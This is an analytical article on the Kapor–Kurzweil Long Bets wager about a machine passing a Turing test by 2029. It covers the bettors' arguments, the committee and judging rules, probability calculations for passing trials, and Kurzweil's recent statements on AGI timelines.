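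Kapor also argued from history that scientists often explain the body by comparing it to the technology of their day, such as the heart to a pump or the brain to a telephone switchboard, and that these comparisons help for a while and then mislead. He predicted that the comparison between brains and computers would eventually mislead too, and would not provide a basis for machines with human-level intelligence. But his heart example works against him. The heart really is a pump, the comparison has lasted for centuries, and surgeons have kept patients alive with mechanical pumps based on it. A comparison with a machine can be correct, and we can't tell from the history of such comparisons alone whether this one is.

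Kurzweil answered that Kapor had the wrong kind of computer in mind. The machines Kurzweil envisioned would work in parallel and organize themselves, as the brain does, and would combine many subsystems built by different methods. He conceded that the brain's signals are not exactly bits, since it uses analog processes under digital control. But digital machines can imitate analog ones, and Caltech professor Carver Mead and others had shown that engineers could also build analog circuits directly, which would be far more efficient. As for hormones, Kurzweil argued that the endocrine system is orders of magnitude simpler than the nervous system and carries very little information by comparison.

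Kurzweil's point that hormones carry little information supports his case, because it makes them easier to simulate. It does not make them unimportant, since a slow signal can have large effects, as it does when someone is badly frightened. On the larger question, he had no more proof than Kapor. He suspected Kapor of believing in some extra "stuff" that no machine could reproduce, and answered that he believed the scale of the nervous system was enough to explain human behavior.

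A machine could pass the test without settling the disagreement, because the judges see only its text. Language models run on digital computers, and their artificial neural networks resemble the brain only loosely. If one passed, Kurzweil would have been right that information processing was enough for the test, and Kapor's prediction that it would be an inadequate basis for human-level machines would look mistaken, at least for conversation. The result would not resolve Kapor's doubt about whether information processing explains consciousness.

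### Failed promises and faster progress

Kapor's last argument was that the field had a pattern of overoptimism, still continuing in 2002. In the 1950s researchers wrote programs that approached human performance at checkers and at proving geometry theorems, and took this as a sign that general intelligence was within reach. More failures than successes followed. In the 1980s investors funded expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, on the promise that they would match those specialists in many fields. The programs could handle facts in narrow, rigid domains but proved fragile outside them, and companies founded on the larger promise went out of business. Kapor said he was criticizing only those who took an extreme position, not most computer scientists in AI.

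Kurzweil agreed about expert systems. He thought much criticism of AI was really criticism of that method. He argued that human intelligence depends mostly on recognizing patterns, which requires a different approach from following rules. He also complained that Kapor had overlooked hundreds of successful uses of "narrow AI", software that performs one kind of task well and that people often stop noticing once it works.

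Kurzweil was right about the method. Language models learn patterns from examples, and nobody writes out rules for how they should talk. But his answer was less complete in 2002 than it seems now, because researchers with a new technique can always blame earlier failures on the old one, as the backers of expert systems could have done. Missed deadlines are a good reason to doubt the next one, even if the technique has improved, but they are weak evidence that the goal is out of reach.

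Kurzweil's remaining reply was that past progress was a bad guide because progress was speeding up. He wrote that its pace doubled every decade, so the next thirty years would bring as much change as 140 years at the pace of 2002. He seems to have counted ten years at twice that pace, ten at four times and ten at eight times:

10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 8 = 140 years

This calculation applies the speed reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the pace rises smoothly, doubling every ten years, thirty years amount to about 101 years of progress at the 2002 rate. The more serious problem is that "progress" in this sense has no unit, so nobody can check whether its pace doubled.

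Kurzweil also asked whether Kapor appreciated how powerful future technology would be, and described it as billions of times more powerful and complex than that of 2002. He counted 28 years until the two men would compare notes. Doubling every year over that period gives a factor of about 270 million. Doubling every 16 months, the slower rate he later reported for computing power per dollar, gives about 2 million. Either is an enormous gain, but Kapor's objection was that speed would not supply what computers were missing. He had not denied that they would become much faster.

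### Kapor since 2022

Searches found no statement by Kapor about the bet since 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. In December 2025 he discussed AI on the podcast The Road to Accountable AI (*Mitch Kapor*, 2025). According to the episode summary, he argued that technologists are too optimistic about technology solving human problems and underestimate its harms. He also expected self-regulation by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to fail, because their incentives to gather power and wealth are too strong. The summary does not mention the bet.

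The complaint about optimism sounds like Kapor's 2002 essay, but there he accused some AI researchers of exaggerating what machines would be able to do. In 2025 he was talking about whether capable machines would be good for people, and he called AI a massive wave of disruptive innovation. Someone with that view could expect either man to win the bet, so the podcast doesn't show whether language models have changed Kapor's mind about the Turing test.

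## How the bet's test is to be run

Kapor and Kurzweil's rules, *A Wager on the Turing Test*, fix the number of people, the length of the interviews and the method of voting. A committee of three has to decide the rest, including matters that could easily affect the result, such as who the judges are and how fast the replies arrive.

To settle the bet between Kapor and Kurzweil, someone has to organize an experiment, which most bets on the site don't require. In *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, Kelly describes the investor Warren Buffett's wager that hedge funds would not beat the S&P 500 stock index after fees, which anyone can settle by comparing two sets of returns. The Long Now Foundation's *Long Bets 02013 Update* (2013) lists several bets the foundation had recently judged, including one on how many miles Americans drive.

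### The committee

Kurzweil and Kapor each take one seat on the committee or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation picks a person it considers qualified to represent a "middle ground" position. If a bettor can't serve or name anyone, the foundation also fills his seat, and must try to find the person who best represents the views in his 2002 essay. For Kapor's seat, it would look for someone who shares his doubts about machines without bodies.

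This arrangement stops either side from packing the panel of judges, and it lets the test go ahead if one of the bettors dies. It also gives the third member considerable influence, since the other two are likely to disagree on important questions. However, the rules do not provide for majority votes. They leave the committee to decide how to resolve deadlocks and include no procedure for when it cannot agree on a method.

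The committee's main task is to prevent cheating. It specifies the equipment, writes instructions for the judges, the foils and the machine, and sets up checks on the integrity of the test. The most obvious fraud would be a person secretly typing the machine's replies. A foil could also give a judge a phrase they had agreed on beforehand. The rules do not list such tricks or prescribe safeguards against them. Where the rules are silent, the committee is supposed to follow Turing's 1950 paper, but that paper leaves many of the same details open.

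### Calling a session

Kurzweil or his designee, any other committee member, or the foundation may call a session. Whoever calls it selects or provides the machine, and each session tests only one machine. For sessions before the final one, a committee member or designee who calls a session must also pay for it or raise the money, which discourages frivolous attempts.

A failed session does not end the bet, so Kurzweil can try again with a better machine. But the foundation can refuse to hold more than two sessions before the final one if it decides that more would be an excessive administrative burden. This spares a small nonprofit from running a test every time a company releases a new chatbot. The rules do not reserve the two sessions for Kurzweil, so Kapor could in principle call and pay for both, enter weak machines, and leave the foundation free to refuse a third. He has little reason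 to spend money that way, and the final session would still take place.

The rules schedule that final session for 2029 but do not specify a month. A late December date would leave no time to repeat the test if the equipment failed. The rules also do not specify who pays for the session, though the foundation is the most likely to, since it keeps half of the growth on the stakes to run the service.

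The choice of machine for the final session could cause more trouble. Several companies may have plausible candidates by then, and the session can test only one. Kurzweil needs a machine to pass, so it would make sense for him to choose, but the rules give him no priority over the others who may call a session.

### Judges and foils

The committee appoints three judges "using its best judgment", and the rules set no requirements for their expertise, though Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) both assumed a capable judge in *Bet 1*. A retired bus driver who has never used a chatbot would be as eligible as a researcher who has studied them for years.

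Kapor's representative would presumably want a researcher as a judge. Kurzweil's representative could reply that Turing's forecast concerned an average interrogator, and that the committee must take its guidance from Turing. The committee could compromise by appointing a mixed panel.

The committee also chooses the three foils. The judges must not know them personally or by reputation, because a judge who recognized a friend's phrasing, or could ask about a shared experience, could tell that this foil was not the machine. The rules do not specify the foils' age, education or first language. These could matter a good deal, since a foil who writes stiffly or gets bored makes the machine look better by comparison.

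Foils must try to respond "in as human a way as possible", as the machine does. The instruction guards against foils helping the machine by imitating a computer for fun. But a foil who tries too hard, with forced slang and deliberate typing errors, may seem less human than one who just chats.

### Who counts as human

The judges, the foils and the committee members must all be Humans, which the rules define as biological people, as understood in 2001, whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, whether an external computer or a neural implant. The definition also excludes anyone genetically engineered to exceed the human level of 2001.

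These provisions keep the human side of the comparison fixed. If foils could have implants that improved their thinking, a machine might fail because the foils had become more capable, or pass because they had started to write like machines. Kurzweil's essay mentions patients who already had implants for Parkinson's disease or hearing loss. These treat medical conditions without enhancing intelligence, so they presumably would not disqualify anyone.

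Read literally, the clause about external computers could exclude anyone whose thinking a computer has improved, which by 2026 might cover most people who use a search engine or a chatbot at work. The committee will probably have to treat it as a ban on computer help during the test. Under that reading, a foil could not ask a chatbot for a witty reply, and a judge could not paste a candidate's messages into software that claims to detect machine-written text. It is less clear whether a judge could look up a fact on the web, or whether a foil's autocorrect would count as machine intelligence.

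The rules define a Computer as any form of nonbiological intelligence and let it use any technology. It may not include a person or living neurons, which rules out a hidden human operator and a device built partly from brain cells. It may simulate neurons, so the rules allow Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain's methods and a complete simulation of one person's brain.

The rules do not limit the machine's size or cost, or forbid it from using the internet. Unless the committee restricts this, the machine could look up the bus routes in the town where it claims to live, while a human foil might have to rely on memory.

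### The interviews

In each trial, three judges each interview all four candidates for two hours per candidate. That is eight hours per judge and 24 hours in total. A session has at least three trials, so it includes at least 72 hours of interviews.

| | One trial | Session of three trials |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 12 | 36 |
| Hours with the machine | 6 | 18 |
| Hours with foils | 18 | 54 |
| Total hours | 24 | 72 |

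The two-hour interviews are 24 times as long as the five-minute conversations in Turing's forecast. The added time makes it harder for a program to pass by joking and changing the subject, as it might in a short chat. Commenting on Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old boy, the Long Now Foundation said it expected two hours to allow much deeper conversation and make a machine much easier to identify. Repeating the trial makes it less likely that one lucky set of conversations will decide the $20,000 bet.

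The rules do not make clear whether the same people take part in all three trials. If they do, each judge conducts 24 hours of interviews and, from the second trial onward, is already familiar with the foils' stories and habits. Using new people for every trial would avoid this, but the committee would then have to find nine judges and nine foils. The committee also has to decide whether a judge does all eight hours of a trial in one day. If so, the order of the interviews matters, because a tired judge may ask the last candidate easier questions.

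The judges and candidates communicate by text, in the style of instant messaging "as that concept is understood in the year 2001". The date excludes voice, video and other features added to later chat programs. In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor wrote that text would be the only information to pass between them, but the timing of replies carries information too. Judges would recognize a machine that answered a difficult question with four polished paragraphs in two seconds. The committee could delay every reply by a set time, or leave the machine's developers to imitate a human typist's timing. The committee's choice of equipment will also determine whether a judge sees each letter as the candidate types it, including hesitations and corrections, or only the finished message.

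### Permission to lie

No candidate has to tell the truth, so the machine may use the fictional life story it will need. The human foils may lie too, so catching a candidate in a lie does not prove that it is the machine. Candidates may also decline to discuss their pasts, though doing so throughout a two-hour interview would look suspicious.

The foils have real lives to describe, which gives them a larger advantage if judges may check what they hear. A judge with a web browser could look up the school where a candidate claims to teach and check its staff list for the name. An honest foil would pass, but a computer that had invented the job probably would not. The committee could avoid the problem by forbidding searches or by telling candidates not to give traceable names.

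The same permission in Kurzweil's rules would seem to let a machine pose as a child who writes in a second language, as Goostman did, although Kurzweil objected to that persona in 2014. The two-hour interviews make the pose harder to keep up, and the committee could forbid it in its instructions. If the committee did not forbid it, Kapor's side would have good reason to complain.

### Changing the rules

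Kurzweil and Kapor can change the rules by agreement, but only if the rules are inconsistent, unfair, infeasible, or in conflict with Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine. If either man is unavailable, this power passes to the committee, where the remaining bettor or his designee is only one of three members.

The terms can be changed on only four grounds, so neither side can reopen them just because developments in AI have hurt its chances of winning. But the grounds are fairly broad. The committee or the bettors could cite infeasibility to rewrite the clause about external computers, reasonably arguing that nobody can find foils who have never been helped by one. They could also cite fairness to justify a standard delay on all replies.

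The ground for changing the rules that concerns Turing's intent is the most open to dispute. If language models became very good at imitating people in conversation but remained poor at much of what educated people do, Kapor could argue that the test no longer measured human-level intelligence and needed to be harder. Kurzweil could answer that, under the rules, a machine that judges cannot reliably distinguish from a human has demonstrated such intelligence. If both men were available and Kurzweil refused to agree to a change, the rules would stand.

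### Where the bet stands

Searches of the Long Now Foundation's website and of news coverage found no sign that anyone had formed a committee or called a session by late 2026. The bettors could have made private arrangements, since the rules do not require them to announce a committee. They have not published any changes to the rules. When Kurzweil reposted *A Wager on the Turing Test* on his website in July 2020, the procedure was the same as in 2002.

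The two men might never need a committee, because Long Bets would let them settle the bet by agreeing on the winner. They have already agreed that one result does not count. After the University of Reading's announcement in 2014, the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the test Goostman had passed was rigorous enough to decide the bet. Kapor replied "Not at all", and Kurzweil had also rejected the result.

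If Kurzweil and Kapor disagree in 2029, they will need the full procedure, which will take time to prepare. The committee has to find judges and foils, settle the questions about delays and web searches, and obtain a machine whose developer will let it pose as a person. The rules set no deadline for any of this before the end of 2029, when Kapor wins if no machine has passed.

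## How the judges' votes decide the winner

After interviewing the four candidates, every judge labels each one human or machine and ranks all four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). *A Wager on the Turing Test* sets one condition for the labels and another for the rankings, and the machine must meet both.

The machine passes the Human Determination Test if at least two of the three judges call it human. It passes the Rank Order Test if its median rank is equal to or greater than the median rank of at least two of the three foils. The median is the middle of the three ranks when sorted, so ranks of 1, 3 and 3 have a median of 3.

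### Two worked votes

Suppose that the foils are Anna, Ben and Dan, that all three judges call the machine human, and that they give these ranks:

| | Machine | Anna | Ben | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Judge 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Median | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The machine passes the Human Determination Test unanimously, but its median rank of 2 is below Anna's 4 and Ben's 3. It beats only Dan, so it fails the Rank Order Test and therefore the trial. Every judge ranked Dan last, so if they knew that exactly one candidate was a machine, they presumably all thought it was Dan.

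This seems hard on Kurzweil, but the judges found the machine less convincing than two of the three people. Without the second condition, one very unconvincing human foil could be enough for the machine to pass.

In another trial the judges disagree more:

| | Machine | Anna | Ben | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Judge 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Median | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

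The machine's median of 3 is now higher than Ben's and Dan's, so it passes the Rank Order Test. If the first two judges also call it human, it passes the trial, even though the third judge ranked it the least human of the four. It would have failed under a rule based on averages, because its average rank of 2.33 is below Ben's 2.67 and it would have beaten only Dan.

The machine always passes the Rank Order Test if at least two judges put it in their top two, because its median rank is then 3 or 4. Only a foil with a median of 4 could be above it, and at most one foil can have that median, since it requires the top rank from two of the three judges. The machine always fails if two judges rank it last.

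The remaining case is a machine with a median of 2, which passes only if at most one foil has a higher median. This requires an unusual split. For example, the three judges might rank the machine, Anna, Ben and Dan (3, 4, 2, 1), (1, 4, 3, 2) and (2, 4, 1, 3). Anna's median is then 4, and the other three each have a median of 2. The machine passes because a tie with a foil counts in its favor.

### Why the rules ask for both votes

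The first contest for the Loebner Prize, held in Boston in 1991, shows how far the two votes can differ. The prize is for programs that converse like people. Ten judges each talked with six programs and two people, for about seven minutes apiece, and each candidate kept to a single topic. Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who was a referee at the contest, describes the scoring in his critical account, *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Each judge ranked the candidates from least to most human, then drew a line in the ranking between those they thought were computers and those they thought were people.

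Five of the ten judges rated the best program as human, but both people had higher average ranks than any program. The winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation", which made nonsensical replies more excusable. The Rank Order Test is meant to catch a program like this, which fools half the judges but seems less human than the people do. Gullible judges may call every candidate human, but the test still requires them to rank the candidates by how human they seem.

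The Human Determination Test keeps a poor machine from winning just because the human foils are unconvincing. Judges might rank the machine above two people who seem even less human, but the machine still fails if they call it a machine. In Boston, judges mistook one of the two humans for a computer three times. Shieber reports that at least one judge did so because she knew more about Shakespeare than the judge thought any human could.

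Judges may also be too suspicious. In a 1952 BBC discussion, Turing said that a jury should judge many times and sometimes face a real man, so that it could not answer "It must be a machine" every time without thinking. The bet includes real people among the four candidates, but its rules don't penalize a judge who calls all four machines, and if two judges did so, even a perfect imitation would fail.

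The committee could prevent this by telling the judges to name exactly one machine. It could also require each judge's human-or-machine verdicts to agree with that judge's ranking. Under the bet's rules, a judge could call the machine human and still rank it below a foil whom the same judge had called a machine. In Boston the two had to agree, because each judge drew the line between humans and machines on the ranking.

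### The odds in a single trial

Suppose that each judge independently calls the machine human with probability *p*. All three do so with probability *p*³, and exactly two do so with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The chance of passing the Human Determination Test is the sum:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = *p*²(3 − 2*p*)

If a machine fools each judge independently with probability *p*, its chance of fooling at least two of the three judges is 0.50 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.84 when *p* is 0.75. When *p* is 0.3, the share in Turing's forecast, the chance is 0.22. Compared with a single judge's vote, requiring a majority raises the machine's chance of passing if *p* is above 0.5 and lowers it if *p* is below it.

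Even if judges cannot tell the machine from a person, the right value of *p*, the chance that a judge calls the machine human, depends on the judges' instructions. A judge who tosses a coin for each candidate calls the machine human half the time. A judge who knows that exactly one of the four candidates is a machine, and guesses which one at random, calls the actual machine human three times out of four. Anyone who has read the bet's published rules knows that there is exactly one machine. Experiments do not supply the value of *p* either. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports pass rates of at least 50%, but its judges had short conversations and chose between one person and one machine.

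If the judges in the Rank Order Test cannot tell the four candidates apart and rank them at random, each judge puts the machine in the top two half the time. The chance that at least two judges do so is also one half, and by the shortcut above, the machine passes whenever that happens.

The unusual split adds a little more. There is a 1/9 chance that only one candidate has a median above 2. If so, there is a 3/4 chance that this candidate is a foil, and then a 3/4 chance that the machine's median is 2 and not 1:

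1/2 + (1/9 × 3/4 × 3/4) = 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16

The result, about 56%, is above one half because ties favor the machine.

The same judges give both the verdicts and the ranks after the same conversations, and a judge who thinks the machine is human will usually rank it fairly high. The two results are therefore not independent, and multiplying them does not give the chance of passing both tests. If separate panels gave the verdicts and the ranks, that chance would be 0.50 × 9/16, or 28%, with *p* at 0.5.

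How much this matters depends on how judges connect the two votes. If they call their top two candidates human and their bottom two machines, any machine that passes the Human Determination Test is in the top two for at least two judges. It therefore passes the Rank Order Test as well, and its chance of passing both is 50%. If judges call only their last-ranked candidate a machine, *p* is 0.75, and any machine that passes the Rank Order Test also passes the Human Determination Test. The chance of passing both is then 9/16, or about 56%, whereas multiplying the chances of passing each test would give 47%.

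On either assumption, a machine that nobody can tell from a person fails a single trial about half the time, as would a person in its place. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, discusses a similar objection by Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, that half of humanity would fail if judges must always call one of two players a machine. Kabbach answers that the test is statistical. Judges differ in what seems normal to them, so a fair result needs many judges and repeated judgments by each.

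### Three trials and no rule for combining them

Under the bet's rules, a session consists of at least three trials. The rules define a pass by the votes of three judges, which are the votes from a single trial, and include no method for combining several trials into a result for the session. If a machine passes the first trial and fails the next two, the rules do not determine who has won.

There are at least three possible readings. One pass might be enough, the machine might have to pass two trials out of three, or it might have to pass all of them. If the trials are independent and the chance of passing each is *q*, the chances of passing the session are 1 − (1 − *q*)³, *q*²(3 − 2*q*) and *q*³:

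| Chance of passing one trial | One pass is enough | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 56% (9/16) | 91.6% | 59.3% | 17.8% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 72.9% |

If a machine has an even chance in each trial, Kurzweil's chance of winning is either one in eight or seven in eight, depending on how the rule is read, and few improvements to the machine would change his odds that much.

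Kurzweil's side could use the text of the rules to argue for the first reading. A computer passes if it meets both conditions, and a machine that meets both in one trial has arguably done what the rules ask. The weakness of this reading is that the other two trials would give the machine more chances to pass instead of guarding against a lucky result. A machine with a 10% chance in each trial would pass more than a quarter of its sessions.

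Kapor's side might prefer the third reading, which resembles an interactive proof, a method from computer science that Shieber (2007) compares with the Turing test in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. In an interactive proof, someone demonstrates knowledge by answering a series of random challenges. A person who is only guessing has an even chance of passing each challenge, so the chance of passing *k* challenges is 1 in 2*ᵏ*, or one in eight for three challenges.

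In Shieber's main example, however, someone who really has the knowledge gets every round right, whereas a machine that imitated people perfectly would pass each of the bet's trials only about half the time. If it had to pass all three, it would fail more than four sessions in five. To pass reliably, a machine would have to seem more human than the human foils, which is more than Turing asked for.

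Two passes out of three seems the most sensible reading, and it matches the two-thirds majority that the rules require of the judges. It doesn't cover every case, because "at least three" allows four trials, which could split evenly. The rules also don't set a deadline for fixing the number of trials. If the committee could add one after seeing the votes, whoever was losing would have a reason to ask for it.

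The committee could also pool all nine verdicts and require at least six of them to be "human". If each verdict were a coin toss, the machine would meet that requirement about 25% of the time, compared with 50% if it had to win a majority of the judges in two of the three trials, even though both methods set the threshold at two thirds.

The committee can probably fill this gap without a formal amendment, and agreeing on a method would be much easier before anyone has seen a vote. The gap also creates uncertainty for forecasters. The Manifold prediction market question *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes the requirement of three trials but depends only on which winner the Long Now Foundation announces.

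### What so few judges can establish

Three verdicts are a very small sample. A machine that fools only one judge in seven on average would still pass the Human Determination Test in 5.5% of trials, and one that fools three quarters of judges would fail it about 16% of the time.

Shieber illustrates the problem with a dartboard that is partly red. Even if three of four darts thrown at random land in the red, the red area may cover less than half the board. If it covers exactly half, at least three of four darts will land there 31% of the time. If 75 of 100 darts land in the red, it is much safer to conclude that red covers more than half the board. Shieber calculates that if something succeeds in at most half of all cases, the chance that it succeeds in more than three quarters of a random sample of *k* cases is below e^(−*k*/16). For 100 cases, this limit is about 1 in 500. For 300, Shieber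 gives a figure of around 1 in 10 billion, but the formula gives about 1 in 140 million, which is still negligible.

A session of three trials produces nine verdicts. For nine cases the formula gives 57%, which is too weak to serve as a guarantee. Nine verdicts can still be strong evidence if they all agree, since a machine that fools half of all judges would fool nine in a row only once in 512 sessions. But the bet does not require unanimity. Under the two-of-three reading, a machine could pass a session with only four of the nine verdicts in its favor, two in each of the trials it passes.

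The calculations also assume that the verdicts are independent. If the same three judges take part in every trial, the nine verdicts come from only three people. A judge with a mistaken idea of what gives a machine away has a third of the votes and may repeat the mistake each time. Kabbach gives an example from an online forum, where one user suggested mentioning September 11th to a candidate because a human would get the reference and a machine probably would not. Another user replied that about 70% of the world's people wouldn't get it either.

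One strength of the bet is that each verdict rests on a long conversation. Shieber's argument is about samples of what a machine says, not the number of judges. A judge who asks a question every two minutes gets 60 answers in a two-hour interview, so nine interviews produce 540. These answers aren't a random sample of all possible conversations, and the votes don't record how many were good. Still, nine verdicts based on two-hour interviews are much better evidence of what a machine can do than nine based on five-minute ones.

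### More sessions, more chances

Luck could play a larger part if there is more than one session, because Kurzweil needs only one pass. Even if the foundation holds only two sessions before the final one, he would have three chances.

If one pass is enough, a machine with a 10% chance of passing each trial has a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) of winning the bet for Kurzweil over three sessions of three independent trials. If it had to pass two of the three trials in a single session, its chance would fall to about 8%.

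## What Kurzweil reaffirmed in 2024

Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Nearer* on June 25, 2024, and kept his prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. He had made the prediction in 1999 and repeated it in 2005. In a March 2024 interview, transcribed in Coconote's *Insights from Ray Kurzweil on AI Future*, he said he had finished the book a year earlier and then delayed it to cover large language models.

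Kurzweil writes that an AI that passes a valid test will have mastered human language and common sense, and he calls the rules of his bet with Kapor much harder than other versions of the test. He had expected that AI would need a wide range of intellectual achievements by 2020 to be on course for 2029. He thinks AI met this condition, and cites *Jeopardy!*, the board game Go, radiology and drug discovery. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, then among the leading models, were extending their abilities to many fields, which he called "encouraging steps on the road to general intelligence".

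He did not claim that either model could pass, and he acknowledged that AI had yet to master some aspects of the test. According to Christopher Wink's reading notes on his blog, Kurzweil lists three shortcomings: contextual memory, common sense and social interaction. A suspicious judge would probe all three over two hours. A machine would have to remember what it said an hour earlier, know that people don't carry pianos on bicycles, and notice when the judge is teasing.

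Kurzweil gave a simpler example in August 2023, in a talk included in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of transcripts from 2022 to 2025. He said a popular language model could discuss philosophy or physics intelligently but could not correctly count the E's in a sentence. Language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, so this failure revealed little about their general ability, but a judge who knew about it could still have used it to identify a machine.

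### Language models and cheap computing

In the book, Kurzweil attributes the success of language models mainly to the falling price of computing. He contrasts the symbolic approach to AI, in which programmers write rules for solving a problem, with the connectionist approach, in which a network of simple units learns from examples. The network strengthens the connections that lead to correct answers and weakens the others. Kurzweil backed the connectionist approach early, and as a teenager he visited Frank Rosenblatt, who had built the Perceptron, a one-layer network that could recognize printed letters.

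The Perceptron failed when the letters changed size or font. Rosenblatt told Kurzweil in 1964 that the solution was to feed each layer's output into another layer, but he had not tried this, and he died in 1971. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that a one-layer network could not solve certain problems, such as telling whether all the lines in a drawing are connected. Kurzweil writes that the book ended most of the funding for the field. Networks with many layers needed more computing power and training examples than researchers had until the mid-2010s. He calculates that computing power per dollar rose about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016, doubling every 18 months.

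This explains well why an old idea began to work when it did, but Kurzweil went further in his interviews. Asked in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) why he had been right and others wrong, he cited his graph of price-performance. He said he had figured that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations per second, and that this would be possible in 2029.

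His 2002 essay had estimated the brain's computing capacity at 20,000 times that figure. He may have meant a trillion calculations per second per dollar, the unit on his graph, in which case $20,000 would buy the capacity he estimated in 2002. Either way, he left out the other half of his original argument, that engineers would learn the brain's methods from detailed scans.

### The remark about poets

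In June 2024, shortly before the book came out, *WIRED* published an interview in which Kurzweil told the journalist Steven Levy that AI might need longer to write as well as the best human poets. In an essay, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known skeptic of current AI, interpreted this to mean that Kurzweil had postponed AGI, perhaps to 2032.

In a June 22 email to Marcus, which Marcus (2024) published, Kurzweil wrote that he had neither revised nor redefined his prediction. He still expected AGI by 2029, and still defined it as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. He added that "a 'mere' AGI" would not have to write as well as the best poets. Marcus corrected his essay and praised Kurzweil for holding to his position, but stood by his own prediction that AGI will not arrive by 2029. The two men had talked at the TED conference about holding a public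 debate.

One of Marcus's readers objected that a machine either has AGI or doesn't, so a separate grade for poetry does not help. That objection is too hasty, because most educated people write poor verse, and a machine that did the same could meet Kurzweil's definition. The more serious problem is that the definition doesn't make clear what "an educated human" means. The best poets are educated humans too, so the definition excludes their work only if the phrase means a typical educated human.

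### Which milestone falls in 2029

For most of the prediction's history, Kurzweil tied the 2029 date to the Turing test. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview he gave while still working on the book, he gave 2029 as the date for a computer passing the test. By 2024 he usually tied the date to AGI as well, and sometimes to AGI alone.

| When | Occasion | What he expected by 2029 |
|---|---|---|
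| March 2023 | Abundance360 summit | A pass in the Turing test, which he equated with matching humans |
| August 2023 | AI for Good summit | A pass, probably before 2029 |
| March 2024 | South by Southwest | A pass and AGI at the same time |
| June 2024 | Science Friday | A pass and AGI, probably sooner |
| June 22, 2024 | Email to Marcus | AGI |
| October 2024 | Peter Diamandis's podcast | AGI, a date he agreed was conservative |
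| March 2025 | Industry event in Barcelona | AGI |

Kurzweil broke most clearly with his earlier position at South by Southwest (SXSW), a festival in Austin, Texas. SXSW's *Featured Session* (2024) lists Nick Thompson of *The Atlantic* with the session, and Silicon Hills News names him as the interviewer. Thompson pointed out that Kurzweil had a very specific definition of the Turing test and asked when a machine would meet it. According to the Coconote transcript, Kurzweil replied that the test "is actually not that significant", because it shows only that a computer can pass for a human being. He said AGI was much more important and would also arrive in 2029, adding that "it all happens at the same time".

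The test matters far more in Kurzweil's book, which came out three months later. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs and writes that passing the Turing test will bring humanity to the fifth, in which people merge their minds with computers. He also treats the test and human-level AI as nearly the same thing. He describes the goal of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, as roughly equivalent to building a machine that could pass the test. He restates his 2029 date for such a machine and compares that date with other people's forecasts for human-level machine intelligence.

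This follows from his 2002 argument that only human-level intelligence could pass a properly designed test. But a human-level machine could still fail, since it also has to hide that it is a machine. Kurzweil accepts this, and said at South by Southwest that developers would have to "dumb it down". So even if his reasoning is correct, AI could reach human level years before it passes the test, and he wins the bet only if it passes.

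His definition of AGI has also varied. At South by Southwest, he defined it as a single computer that can do everything any human can do. In an October 2024 interview in *Ray Kurzweil*, he told Diamandis that the AI of 2029 would match or beat any human at anything. According to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, a summary of a 2025 podcast interview, he described AGI as matching what an expert in every field can do, "all at the same time". All three definitions seem to include the best poets, whom he had excluded in his email to Marcus.

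An AI that could do the work of any typical graduate would meet the definition in Kurzweil's email but not his other three, so he used the easiest of his definitions when someone accused him of missing his date. He probably did not choose it because it was the easiest, since people often speak loosely in interviews. Anyone judging the AGI forecast at the end of 2029 will have to decide which definition counts, and the one in the email is the best choice because he wrote it deliberately to settle what he meant.

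Kurzweil expects people to agree only gradually that a machine has passed the Turing test. He told Thompson that some people already claimed GPT-4 had passed, that such claims would continue for perhaps two or three years, and that eventually everybody would accept them. In October 2024 Diamandis suggested that machines had passed the original form of the test some time ago without anyone noticing. Kurzweil agreed, but thought the matter would not be beyond doubt for another four or five years, and that by then people would dismiss the news as "old hat".

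This resembles the gradual process he had described in 1990 and fits the way opinion about AI tends to change. But general agreement that AI can pass the Turing test would not win him the bet unless Kapor also agreed or someone ran the test.

In Barcelona in March 2025, Kurzweil said without qualification that AGI would arrive by 2029. Searches found no sign that he has changed the date since, and no statement from him on the subject in 2026.

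### The Stanford story

Kurzweil often supports his forecast with a story about how lonely it once was. After his 1999 book came out, he says, Stanford University held a conference on his prediction, and the experts who came thought the milestone was about a hundred years away. The story has several versions:

| When he told it | Who came | What they thought |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI experts from around the world | 80% agreed that a computer would pass the Turing test, but in 100 years |
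| June 2024 | About a thousand people | Everybody agreed it would happen, in 100 years on average |
| October 2024 | Several hundred people | 80% thought it would take 100 years |
| March 2025 | Several hundred AI experts | About 80% agreed that AGI would come, but in 100 years |

Kurzweil sometimes gives 80% as the share who thought the milestone was possible at all, and sometimes as the share who thought it was a century away. The milestone also changes from the Turing test to AGI. In the October version, he includes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among those who expected it to take a century, and adds that Hinton has since admitted he was wrong. The blurb for a talk Kurzweil gave in September 2024 attributes the hundred-year estimate to "experts" without mentioning the conference.

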